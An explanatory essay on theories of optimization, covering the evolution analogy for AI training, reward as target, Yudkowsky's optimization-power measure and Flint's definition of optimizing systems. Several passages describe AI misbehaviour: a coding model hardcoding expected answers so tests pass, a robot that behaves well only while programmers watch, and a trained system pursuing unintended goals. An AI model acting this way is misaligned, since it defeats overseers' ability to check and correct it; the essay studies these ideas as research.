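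Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, compares a population to a streetcar that makes temporary stops before its final one. A mutation that gave resistance to malaria without causing sickle-cell disease would let the sickle-cell population evolve further, and in the long run such mutations might remove every genetic obstacle to the best trait. Whether they do depends on how often they arise and how long the environment stays the same, which we can't learn from theory alone. Birch therefore recommends looking for the conditions under which fitness is at a maximum, then showing that they held when a particular trait evolved.

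As Symons (1990) argues in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about its past. An adaptation may therefore no longer help anyone reproduce, and counting children today won't show whether a trait is an adaptation.

### Executing adaptations

John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two of the founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". A 2007 essay by Yudkowsky made the slogan familiar to people who write about AI. The LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the idea with taste. People who have eaten too many calories and too few vitamins still like cheeseburgers, because human taste evolved when calories were scarce. If taste buds tracked fitness, these people would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Natural selection can't correct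 one person's appetite, because it only makes appetites more or less common over generations.

The slogan is compatible with organisms having goals. A chess program executes instructions, and it also searches for winning moves. In *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander says that natural selection gave him hunger, but he worked out himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating some cheese. To test whether people seek genetic fitness, we have to look at cases where it conflicts with their other goals. Alexander wants children but has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks, though that would be one of his best opportunities to spread his genes.

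### From human evolution to AI

Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this fact about humans as a warning in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Developers train most AI models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. The argument compares this with natural selection, and its steps are roughly these:

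1. Natural selection shaped human brains according to how well they spread the genes that built them.
2. Humans mostly don't try to spread their genes, even now that they know what genes are.
3. In ancestral conditions, desires for things like sex and sweet food led to much the same behaviour as a desire to spread genes would have, so natural selection could settle on those desires instead.
4. Gradient descent also works from results, so it can settle on any goal that produces high scores during training.
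5. A more capable system will meet new conditions, or create them, and there the goals will lead to different behaviour, as they did when humans invented contraceptives.
6. An AI system trained on one objective may therefore pursue another.

Alexander imagines a robot trained on sunny days to put strawberries in a metal bucket. It might instead learn to throw them at the brightest thing in sight, which during training was the bucket. At night it would throw them at a streetlight, just as skilfully as before, though nobody wanted it to. This kind of failure is most worrying if the trained system is a mesa-optimizer, a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, because it could then pursue the wrong goal by means nobody saw in training.

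Step 6 is only the claim that this may happen. Soares expects something worse, that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up. He calls this the "sharp left turn". In 2025, he and Yudkowsky restated the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the economist Robin Hanson's summary in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), they hold that knowing how a mind was trained is little help in predicting what it will want in other circumstances. Their examples include ice cream, artificial sweeteners and the peacock's tail, all of which would have been hard to predict from natural selection alone. These examples support the claim that unexpected desires can arise, but they don't show how often this happens or how different an AI's desires would be from the ones its developers intended.

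### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala objects to the first step, arguing that natural selection favours particular traits at particular times and that fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Out of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene version, 48 have one and 16 have none. He lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each copy of the light version leaves 45 copies on average and each copy of the dark version leaves 32.5, so the light version rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies. He says he was optimizing for lightness, and the fitness numbers just record how much he favoured it. The equations would be the same if birds had eaten the moths he kept from breeding. *Concepts of fitness and selection (2013)* similarly argues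 that fitness, on each of four common definitions, measures the intensity of natural selection, and that biologists can state the basic theory without using fitness.

A commenter on Sotala's essay agrees that "fitness is the objective" is sloppy shorthand but thinks breeding and natural selection differ. A breeder starts with a preference, and which moths reproduce depends on it. In nature, the colour that spreads depends on what helps moths survive and reproduce. English moths became darker when soot blackened the cities and lighter again when the air improved, so survival and reproduction look more like a constant target than either colour does. Another commenter points out that if animals move from a cold place to a warm one, one can say that natural selection favoured long fur and then short fur, or that it favoured "long fur if cold, otherwise short" all along. Some animals do follow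 that rule. Both descriptions fit the same gene frequencies, so choosing between them can't settle what an AI will want.

Sotala's other objection is more substantial, because it concerns the second step. He thinks people still pursue most of the things natural selection favoured, including children, and have always weighed children against other things. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have small families, while farmers, whose children can work, have large ones. Many foragers limited family size by infanticide long before modern contraception. He cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, so the other 78% had children or wanted them. An AI trained only to care about human welfare, without competing desires, might hold on to its goal better than humans have.

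The first commenter replies that the argument doesn't depend on new desires, because old desires can have new results, especially when they don't specify the means. Curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible, and now it leads them to build rockets. Fear of death and concern for others are ancient, but only recently could people act on them by eradicating smallpox. Sotala accepts that behaviour may drift away from its original function, but rejects the stronger conclusion that it will become unrecognizable. He thinks people of the distant past would have understood why doctors wanted to end smallpox, and might have cheered them on.

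Soares makes a similar distinction in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He hopes it is uncontroversial that people trade off genetic fitness against other things. He also claims, more controversially, that the future would not be particularly good if an AI cared about goodness only in the way that humans care about genetic fitness. Sotala's 78% figure doesn't refute this, since people can want two children and still pass up most chances to spread their genes.

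In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell looks instead at the size of the human population. He points out that intelligence could have wiped humans out, but has made them enormously successful by the standard of fitness. Population size doesn't show what people are trying to do, though, and it doesn't measure natural selection, which depends only on relative numbers of offspring.

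### Is reward the target?

The AI researcher Alex Turner questions the same kind of wording in machine learning. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and then changes so that it gets higher rewards in future. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that this doesn't show that the system wants reward. He discusses "policy gradient" methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions.

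For example, in a simple version of such a method, a robot chooses between going left and going right. The probability of going left is 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is an adjustable number that starts at 0, so the probability starts at 50%. After the robot goes left, the method multiplies the reward by the probability that the robot would have gone right, and adds the result to θ. If the reward is 1, θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of going left rises to about 62%. If the reward is 0, θ stays the same. The reward determines the size of the adjustment, much as fitness measures the strength of natural selection in Sotala's account. The calculation doesn't require the robot to know that rewards exist.

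Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would choose the reward over the pizza. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program instead of solving the problem isn't necessarily a reward optimizer. It may just have learned to make tests pass.

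According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Some systems predict the reward that each possible plan would bring and choose the plan with the highest. Even a policy gradient method could in principle produce a system that has learned to do this internally. Turner later added a note limiting his essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Developers themselves aim for high reward, as the title of *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* suggests, and they can discard any design that fails to get it.

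Turner's argument is only partly an objection to Soares and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training hard on an exact objective doesn't create a system that pursues that objective, and he gave humans and genetic fitness as his example. Turner agrees that a system needn't learn to pursue what it is scored on. He disagrees with anyone who assumes that the score was the system's goal, or a statement of what its developers valued.

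### Are the two processes similar enough?

Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, disputes the comparison itself in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and natural selection changes the next generation's traits only slightly. Humans became far more capable once culture allowed them to keep some of that learning. If each generation learns 100 useful things and passes on nothing, no generation knows more than 100. If each passes on half of what it knows, the total approaches 200, and if each passes on 99%, the total approaches 10,000. AI systems already keep what they learn from one round of training to the next, so Pope sees no reason to expect them to repeat the human jump.

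*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that this is misleading about evolutionary history. Other species also pass on some learning, such as the songs that young birds pick up from older ones, so culture alone may not explain why humans pulled so far ahead. Pope's conclusion depends on that explanation. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that evolution provides no evidence about the speed of AI progress if we understand what caused the human jump and that cause is absent from AI. Even if Pope is right on both counts, he has shown only that AI abilities need not leap ahead, and a system that improves gradually could still have learned the wrong goal.

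In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, argues that natural selection could not have made humans care directly about inclusive genetic fitness, because their ancestors had no such concept. Alexander had used the same fact to explain why natural selection produced substitutes such as a sex drive, since no reptile or early hominid could have understood what an allele is. Current AI systems, by contrast, learn early in training what people mean by "helpful" and "honest", so training could build their motives out of those concepts. Humans are therefore a poor guide to systems that have the relevant concepts. Carlsmith grants that a system can have a concept without caring about it, and people who learn about genetic fitness rarely make it their goal.

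Other replies to the 2025 book argue for a different comparison or for none. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a particular task is more like selective breeding than natural selection. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published by the AI company Mechanize, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of a theory that data could refute. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* says that researchers no longer need the analogy, since they can observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions.

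In an earlier fictional dialogue, *The Standard Analogy*, one character gives the usual defence, which is that human evolution is our only example of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence, and that its differences from gradient descent don't affect the lesson. But a single example is weak evidence about how often something happens, and direct tests of AI systems should count for more where they are available. Those tests can also mislead, because a system might behave well only while it is being watched. Alexander illustrates this with a cleverer version of his strawberry robot. If it understood that the programmers would retrain it for throwing fruit at a streetlight, it could use the bucket for as long as they were watching.

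## Optimization as reaching an unlikely, preferred outcome

People often want to say how much natural selection has achieved, whether or not it has a target, and to compare that with the work of an engineer or a computer program. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring achievement by how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without the process. The calculation uses only the result, so it applies equally to an eye, a game of chess or a tidy room.

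### The formula

The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and may include ties.
2. Fix a baseline, which gives the probability p of each outcome in the absence of optimization. In the simplest case, all outcomes are equally likely.
3. Add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome at least as good as the one reached.
4. Take minus the base-2 logarithm of the total.

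The optimization power of reaching outcome x is therefore

OP(x) = −log₂ Σ p(y), summed over every outcome y at least as good as x

Suppose a puzzle has eight equally likely states. State 8 is the best, state 7 is second best, and the other six are equally bad. Someone who leaves the puzzle in state 8 scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. Two states are at least as good as state 7, so reaching it scores −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits. All eight are at least as good as any of the bad ones, so leaving the puzzle in a bad state scores 0. The score also depends on the baseline probabilities. If shaking the puzzle put it in state 8 half the time, solving it would score only 1 bit.

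Yudkowsky used logarithms because interesting results are extremely improbable. A trillion random attempts correspond to only about 40 bits, and shuffling a book's letters at random would take vastly more attempts to produce one of Shakespeare's plays.

The formula uses only a ranking of outcomes, so it doesn't depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions are equally likely, setting it correctly counts as 1 bit of optimization, the same as correctly setting a switch that only controls a lamp.

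### Ten million bits

The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that the score doesn't match how hard a task is. His first task is to output ten million bits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. His second task is to output ten million bits that make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success scores less. If a million of the bits in one good file could take any value without spoiling the song, there would be at least 2^1,000,000 good files, and the score would be at most 9,000,000 bits. Yet the second task takes far more work than the first, which a beginner can program in a line or two.

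Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the solution immediately, inventing a short program in their heads without apparent effort. A mind that found it easy to sing MP3s but couldn't see the pattern might struggle over every bit. The first task really is harder for someone who guesses at random and learns only whether each guess succeeded. He thought that what humans find impressive depends on many facts about humans, so it has to be built out of a more basic notion, optimization power. For example, people who admire a chess program count the work of writing it once, but the program has to find good moves in every game.

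Another commenter pointed out that the tester could give more information, such as how many neighbouring pairs differ. Someone could then go along the string, flip every bit from a given point onwards, and keep the flip if the number drops. This takes one test per pair, so the first task needs about ten million tests instead of something like 2^9,999,999. No such simple procedure is known for finding nice songs.

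One could also change the baseline to give more weight to outputs that short programs can produce, as a commenter suggested. If a 200-bit program prints ten million zeros, a random program will do so with a probability of at least about 1 in 2^200, so the first task scores no more than about 200 bits. A nice song would probably need a much longer program and so score higher. Ord's example is therefore a good argument against treating all strings as equally likely, but not against the rest of the formula. However, the score now depends on the programming language and on the assumption that results with short programs are easy to reach.

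### Power and effort

Optimization power describes how improbable a result was, while effort is the number of attempts, time or computation used to find it. For random guessing, the two are closely related, because each extra bit of optimization power doubles the number of guesses needed. A computer that tests a million random options per second will typically find a solution of about 29 bits in ten minutes and one of about 48 bits in ten years, which is about half a million times as long for 19 more bits.

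With other methods, the same number of bits can take very different amounts of computation. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true. Suppose a subtraction problem has a 1,000-bit answer, and a formula has 1,000 true-or-false variables and exactly one solution. A random guess has a 1 in 2^1,000 chance of being right for either problem, so both score 1,000 bits. A computer can do the subtraction almost instantly, but nobody knows a method that solves every such formula in a reasonable time.

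Problems have no standard effort, because how hard a search is depends on who is searching. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that if an algorithm does better on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on another. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky says there is no absolute easiness except relative to simple random choice, which he uses as his base case. This makes the score independent of any particular search method, but it also means we can't use the score to choose a method.

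Another critic on Armstrong's post objected that exhaustive search, which tries every option, gets the highest possible score. The reply was that the score should be for a whole system, including its hardware and its deadline. An AI that spends a year searching and is smashed before it produces anything scores zero. So it makes sense to measure the optimization power of a particular computer running an exhaustive search for ten minutes, but not of exhaustive search in general. Yudkowsky accounts for resources separately, in his definition of intelligence.

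The score also doesn't measure how much the optimizer had to know. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) shows that a single bit of observation can make an arbitrarily large difference to the score. Suppose an owner wants a machine's 1,000 random bits set to zero, and the machine does this only if the owner sets a lever to match a hidden coin toss. An owner who guesses succeeds half the time and averages about 500 bits of optimization. One who looks at the coin always gets 1,000. If the machine had a million bits, looking at the coin would add half a million to the average.

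### The coin and the puzzle solver

One of Yudkowsky's commenters imagines an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin doesn't land heads on its next flip. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy, to power a search for any sign that it was tricked and the coin still exists. By Yudkowsky's formula, the AI has exerted slightly less than 1 bit of optimization, because without the AI the coin had a slightly better than even chance of not landing heads.

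This happens because the goal limits the score. No outcome can score more than the best ones, which here have a baseline probability of about half. Extra certainty also adds little, since raising the AI's chance of success from 99.9% to 99.9999% increases its average score by less than a thousandth of a bit. A low score therefore doesn't show that a system is weak or harmless.

Yudkowsky's essay offers a partial answer. He says we can call a Toyota Corolla optimized because of what it is useful for, even if nobody values it for its own sake. Similarly, a Dyson sphere would score an enormous number of bits as an energy collector, because very few arrangements of matter capture as much starlight. But that score uses a different ordering of outcomes, so someone who wants to know how dangerous the AI is would have to choose which of its intermediate goals to measure.

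The puzzle with eight states comes from a commenter who was worried about repetition. If a machine always solves it, one run scores 3 bits. Two runs have 64 possible pairs of results, and only one pair is as good as two solutions, so together they score 6 bits. It seems odd that a machine should become more powerful by repeating the same task.

The commenter solves this by calling the original number the pressure exerted on a particular occasion, and defining power as the average pressure expected from the machine. If the machine reaches state 8 with 90% probability and state 7 otherwise, its power is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2, or 2.9 bits, however often it runs. This definition also separates ability from luck. A machine that nearly always reaches state 8 might happen to reach state 7 in two of three runs, averaging 2.33 bits, although its power is almost 3.

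Even the rule that pressure adds up across runs assumes that each run is judged separately. If the machine reaches state 7 and then state 8, adding gives 2 + 3 = 5 bits. But if its owner doesn't care which run had the better result, three of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good (7 then 8, 8 then 7, and 8 twice), and the score for the two runs together is log₂(64/3), or about 4.4 bits.

### What would have happened anyway?

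The choice of baseline can change an optimization score from about zero to millions of bits. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) imagines an ordering that ranks "the laws of physics hold" above a huge number of ways of breaking them. If the baseline gives every outcome equal weight, a stone that obeys the laws of physics gets a very high score. A baseline in which those laws almost always hold fixes this by giving the stone a score close to zero.

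*Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore uses a default distribution, which is what we would expect if the agent did nothing or took some default action. In an example from the discussion below it, someone has built a robot to tidy a room and thinks the room would have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without it. When the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits.

A critic objected that this makes optimization depend on the observer's ignorance. Someone who knew everything about the robot would not be surprised by the tidy room, so the robot would no longer count as an optimizer. But the baseline describes the room without the robot, and learning how the robot works doesn't change that. If the builder became surer that the room would stay untidy without the robot, with a 1 in 4,096 chance of being wrong, the score would rise to 12 bits. For those who dislike imagined alternatives,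 the reply recommends setting up the same messy room many times, with and without the robot, and comparing the results.

The experiment works for robots because we can take them out of the room. Abram Demski, who researches theories of agents, raises a harder case in a passage quoted below *Optimisation Measures* (2023), the sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Yudkowsky had described a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. A natural baseline is that the friend turns at random. If there are ten intersections with three choices each, and only one sequence of turns gets them there on time, the friend scores log₂(3¹⁰), or about 15.8 bits. If the baseline is a car with no driver, there is no chance of arriving, and the score is infinite.

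Yudkowsky expects his friend to get there by some route whatever happens at each intersection, so neither baseline matches what he expects. To construct the baseline, he has to forget that his friend has a goal while keeping his other beliefs. Demski suspects that any precise procedure for doing this would already have to recognize agents. He thinks the measure is better for checking a suspected agent than for finding agents. Alex Flint's later definition of an optimizing system relies instead on whether a system keeps reaching the same few states from many starting points.

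### Is a high score evidence of an optimizer?

Yudkowsky says that highly optimized outcomes are strong evidence for optimization, because they would be very surprising without it. A commenter replied that this resembles a well-known mistake about p-values. The formula uses the probability of doing at least this well by chance. To weigh the evidence, we need the likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of the exact outcome with and without an optimizer.

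Suppose we find the puzzle in state 7, which scores 2 bits, and suspect a machine that reaches state 8 in 99% of its runs and state 7 in the other 1%. Chance produces state 7 with a probability of 12.5%, so the result is 12.5 times more likely without the machine. In the commenter's example, every possible optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, so an outcome of 10 bits counts against optimization, even though an outcome at least that good had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring without it. The score is a better guide if an optimizer is about equally likely to produce any number of bits, but that is an additional assumption.

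We also have to know what the optimizer wanted. Any sequence of 30 coin flips scores 30 bits for a mind that wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky deals with this by asking whether assuming a goal shortens the description of what we see. Here it doesn't, because specifying the desired sequence also takes 30 bits. If a coin always comes up heads, it is simpler to say so than to add that heads is the coin's goal. Goals are worth mentioning when we can predict the final outcome but not the steps that lead to it, as with the drive to the airport.

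*What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) concludes that Yudkowsky has described how to make inferences about optimization, and that his definition can't help identify the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky didn't expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. He compared the measure to perfect Bayesian reasoning, an ideal that nobody can carry out but that practical methods are meant to approximate.

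### Bringing in utilities

Armstrong mainly objected that the measure shows how hard a solution is to find by chance, but not how good it is. An AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is not an AI to fear. A commenter gave an example in which every solution has a value between 0 and 1, and half are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach 0.99, and the next hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. Another commenter saw no problem with this, since the example shows only that there is little left to gain. But a ranking of solutions is not enough to measure how much an AI can improve or damage things.

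Alex Altair, in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012), based a measure on expected utility, the average utility weighted by probability. He wanted optimization power to be positive when expected utility is rising and negative when it is falling. He also wanted constant positive power to make expected utility grow exponentially. Dividing the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value satisfies both conditions. For a single action, this becomes

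OP = (E_a(u) − E_p(u)) / |E_p(u)|

where E_a(u) is the expected utility with the action and E_p(u) is the expected utility by default. Raising it from 10 to 12 scores 0.2. But adding 90 to every utility leaves all the agent's choices the same, and the improvement is now from 100 to 102, which scores 0.02. The formula makes sense only if utility has a natural zero. Altair suggested one, on the grounds that a process with no resources at all can't do anything. He has since argued for defining optimization with a preference ordering and leaving utilities out.

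*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to keep Yudkowsky's bits while taking utilities into account. The idea is that the second best of three outcomes should score more if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The proposed measure starts from how far each outcome's utility exceeds that of the worst outcome, w. Let G be the sum of p(y)(u(y) − u(w)) over all outcomes, and let G(x) be the same sum over outcomes at least as good as x. Then

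OP(x) = −log₂(G(x)/G)

This formula fails in the case that motivated it. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 9 and 10, reaching the middle one scores −log₂(19/19) = 0. If the middle outcome is worth 1 instead of 9, the score is still −log₂(11/11) = 0. The worst outcome adds nothing to either sum, so the second worst always scores 0.

Both 2023 posts give another reason for rejecting it: an outcome that never happens can change the score. They say that adding an impossible but terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low, but by the formula, it makes the score approach Yudkowsky's. Adding an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to the example with 0, 9 and 10 raises the best outcome's score from 0.93 to 1.58 bits, almost exactly Yudkowsky's log₂ 3. The objection still holds, because an impossible outcome shouldn't affect the score at all.

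John Wentworth converts utilities into probabilities, giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to making the description of the outcome as short as possible on average, using a code based on those probabilities. But *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows that each extra bit is then the same as an extra unit of utility. Raising utility from 0 to 2 gains 2 bits. Multiplying all the utilities by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the same improvement then gains 20 bits.

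### The smallest change that would do as well

*Optimisation Measures* lists what a good measure of optimisation should do. It should change smoothly when probabilities or utilities change slightly. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, should make no difference. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score zero, and one with higher expected utility should score higher. Choosing at random between two actions should score the weighted average of their scores.

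Yudkowsky's measure fails some of these tests. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always reaches the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with an even chance of the best or the worst outcome has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

The post proves that any measure with all these properties is just expected utility with a chosen zero and unit. One such measure divides the improvement in expected utility by the utility gap between two reference outcomes. If an action raises expected utility from 5 to 7 and the gap is 4, the action scores 0.5. This measure meets the formal requirements but adds little to expected utility itself. A cleverer choice of unit might be more informative, so the result doesn't rule out every interesting measure.

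The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the requirement about weighted averages. His measure is the smallest disturbance to the default that would have produced a result at least as good:

OP = the minimum of D(p‖q) over every distribution q with E_q(u) ≥ E_a(u)

D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a probability distribution p is from another, q. It is the sum of p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. If a robot tidies a room and also repaints it, but its owner cares only about tidiness, the repainting adds nothing to the score, because a smaller disturbance would have been as good. This version applies when expected utility rises. When it falls, the score is minus the smallest disturbance needed to get back to a result as good as the default.

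| Measure | Same score if utilities are multiplied by a positive number | Same score if a constant is added | Zero if expected utility is unchanged | Higher expected utility always scores more | Random mixture scores the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Altair | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescaled expected utility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
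| Garrabrant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Garrabrant's measure, by contrast, gives the AI with the coin credit for its obsessive precautions. If the coin would otherwise have had an even chance of landing heads, a 90% chance of preventing heads scores 0.74 bits, a 99.9% chance about 4, a 99.9999% chance about 9, and certainty scores infinity. But a person who could simply turn the coin over with complete certainty would also score infinity, so the measure still doesn't show how much effort or technology was involved.

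A commenter questioned the requirement that higher expected utility always get a higher score. Someone who wants money might earn more from a menial job than from robbing a person at gunpoint and getting away with it, but the robbery is harder. A co-author agreed that wanting a measure of difficulty is reasonable, and said the requirement was meant to count only useful optimization. The post also concedes that the analogy with information theory may put form over substance, and that it might be better to choose a measure with a specific use in mind.

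## Optimization as movement toward a target despite disturbance

*The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of states from any state in a larger set, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. For example, a ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from almost any point on the slopes, and rolls back if someone kicks it a little way uphill. Optimization power doesn't capture this tendency, because it compares a result only with what would have happened by default.

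The definition has four parts. The configuration space contains every state the system could be in, such as every position of the ball. The target set contains the states toward which the system tends. The basin of attraction contains the starting states from which the system tends toward the target set, and it must be larger than that set. A disturbance is any change imposed on the state while the system is moving toward the target set.

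Flint treats an optimizer and what it acts on as parts of one system. A robot, the vase it moves and the room may together be an optimizing system, but the robot alone is not. This avoids the difficulty Demski saw in Yudkowsky's measure, because one can apply the definition without first identifying an agent or imagining the world without its goal.

### Finding a square root

A computer can find the square root of two by looking for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. The expression is zero when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. Flint uses gradient descent, which here means repeatedly moving a guess a little way down the slope:

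new x = x − step size × 4x(x² − 2)

At a first guess of 1, the slope is −4, so a step size of 0.05 gives a second guess of 1.2. The next two are 1.334 and 1.393. The true value is about 1.414, and once the guesses are close to it, each step cuts the remaining error to about a fifth of its previous size.

Suppose someone pauses the program at 1.393 and overwrites the guess with 2. The next guess is 1.2, and the program repeats the same sequence from there. Given enough time, it produces the same answer to the last digit. Most programs can't recover like this. If someone overwrites an important variable while a web server is handling a request, the server will probably crash or send the wrong page.

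The basin of attraction is narrower than the one Flint gives, which includes every number the computer can store. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, where the expression is also zero. A guess of 0 never moves, because the slope there is zero. Large guesses overshoot. From 3 the program jumps to −1.2 and again ends at the negative root, while from 4 it goes to −7.2, then 64.6, then about −54,000, and never comes back.

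With this step size, every positive guess below √7 (about 2.65) leads to the positive root, and every guess further from zero than √12 (about 3.46) diverges. Cutting the step size to 0.01 raises the first limit to about 5.2, but the program needs more steps. The target set could also include the negative root, but guesses of 0 or very large numbers would still fail. The program still meets the definition, which requires a basin larger than the target set but not an unlimited one.

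### Builders, trees and billiard balls

Flint's second example is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. The target set contains every state in which a house matching the blueprint stands in the chamber. If someone sneaks in at night and takes down a wall, the builders rebuild it the next day. They couldn't recover if the intruder scrambled all the atoms in the chamber, because that would destroy the builders too.

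A tree in a sealed block of air and soil also qualifies. It can start as a seed or a sapling, and it grows toward the largest size that its biology and surroundings allow. Cutting off a branch changes the tree's final shape but doesn't stop it from growing, so the target set has to include many shapes. Some trees can grow a new trunk after being cut down.

Flint says that billiard balls bouncing around a table and a satellite in orbit, by contrast, are not optimizing systems. If someone moves one ball, the balls will probably come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite is more predictable, but a push puts it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

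### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Robustness is the range of disturbances a system can withstand, in both kind and size. A ball in a valley rolls back to the bottom after a push, but a barrier across the slope will stop it. A capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. Flint therefore calls the ball alone a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, with no sharp line between them.

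The robot also adds weaknesses. Changing a single bit in a critical part of its memory might disable it, while hardly any change that small would stop a ball from rolling. So the system with the robot copes better with large obstacles but worse with microscopic damage. Flint doesn't give a rule for combining these two kinds of robustness into one score, so it isn't always clear which of two systems is more robust.

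Duality is the extent to which a system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part that it optimizes. The robot and the vase divide easily, but a tree doesn't. Natural selection helps explain why seeds that grow into trees exist, but it doesn't drive the growth of this particular tree. DNA isn't a separate optimizer either, because it needs the cell's machinery to make proteins, and the cell needs the roots and leaves to supply it.

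When a system divides clearly into an optimizer and what it optimizes, the latter can often withstand a lot of disturbance, while the optimizer breaks easily. A commenter on the essay considered using this difference to identify the optimizer but decided that it was only a rule of thumb. A well-designed AI, for example, might keep working after one of its servers failed, and it would still be the optimizer.

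A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target that it reaches just as well as the old one. Reversing a sign in the robot's code could make it push the ball to the top of the valley. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. A tree is an intermediate case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

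Flint thinks retargetability may point to something like the concept of an agent. The effect of a change also depends on which part of the system is changed. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too low, the house settles two degrees warmer, whereas damage to the boiler just makes the heating worse.

### The bottle cap and the liver

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had raised two problems for Yudkowsky's way of thinking about optimization. The first is that it gives a bottle cap a high score for optimization power, though hardly anyone would call a bottle cap an optimizer. Suppose a bottle takes up a thousandth of a room. Without a cap, ten water molecules could wander anywhere in the room, and the chance of finding all ten in the bottle would be 1 in 10³⁰. If someone wants the water in the bottle, the cap scores about 100 bits, and far more for a real bottle, which contains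 vastly more molecules.

Flint gives two reasons why a capped bottle of water isn't an optimizing system. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the basin of attraction is no larger than the target set. And if someone moves a water molecule outside the bottle, it has no tendency to go back in. He regards the second reason as a restatement of the first.

A reader objected that the first reason depends on how one chooses the basin. She imagined a special cap that lets molecules in but not out. Molecules bouncing around a sealed room would eventually hit the cap and get trapped, until all the water was in the bottle. If we considered only states in which the water was already inside, we would have to say that this bottle was not an optimizing system either. It is better to consider every position in the room. The bottle with the special cap then counts as an optimizing system and the ordinary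 one doesn't, so Flint's second reason is the one that rules out the ordinary bottle.

Requiring the basin to be larger than the target set also rules out some goals of preserving something. Another commenter imagined a highly capable AI that wants a chess set to stay in a certain position for as long as possible, but doesn't care what happens once someone has disturbed it. The AI never restores the position, so if we consider only the chess set, it looks like a bottle cap. One could reply that if a child approaches the board, the AI will turn the child away. In a configuration space that includes the child, the system does tend to return to states in which the board is safe.

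Filan's second problem concerns the human liver. A person would be very unlikely to have a high income without a liver, so the liver might count as optimizing for income under Yudkowsky's measure. Flint answers that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, but we shouldn't expect to find one part responsible for the optimizing. He compares looking for such a part to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump is what really makes a car move.

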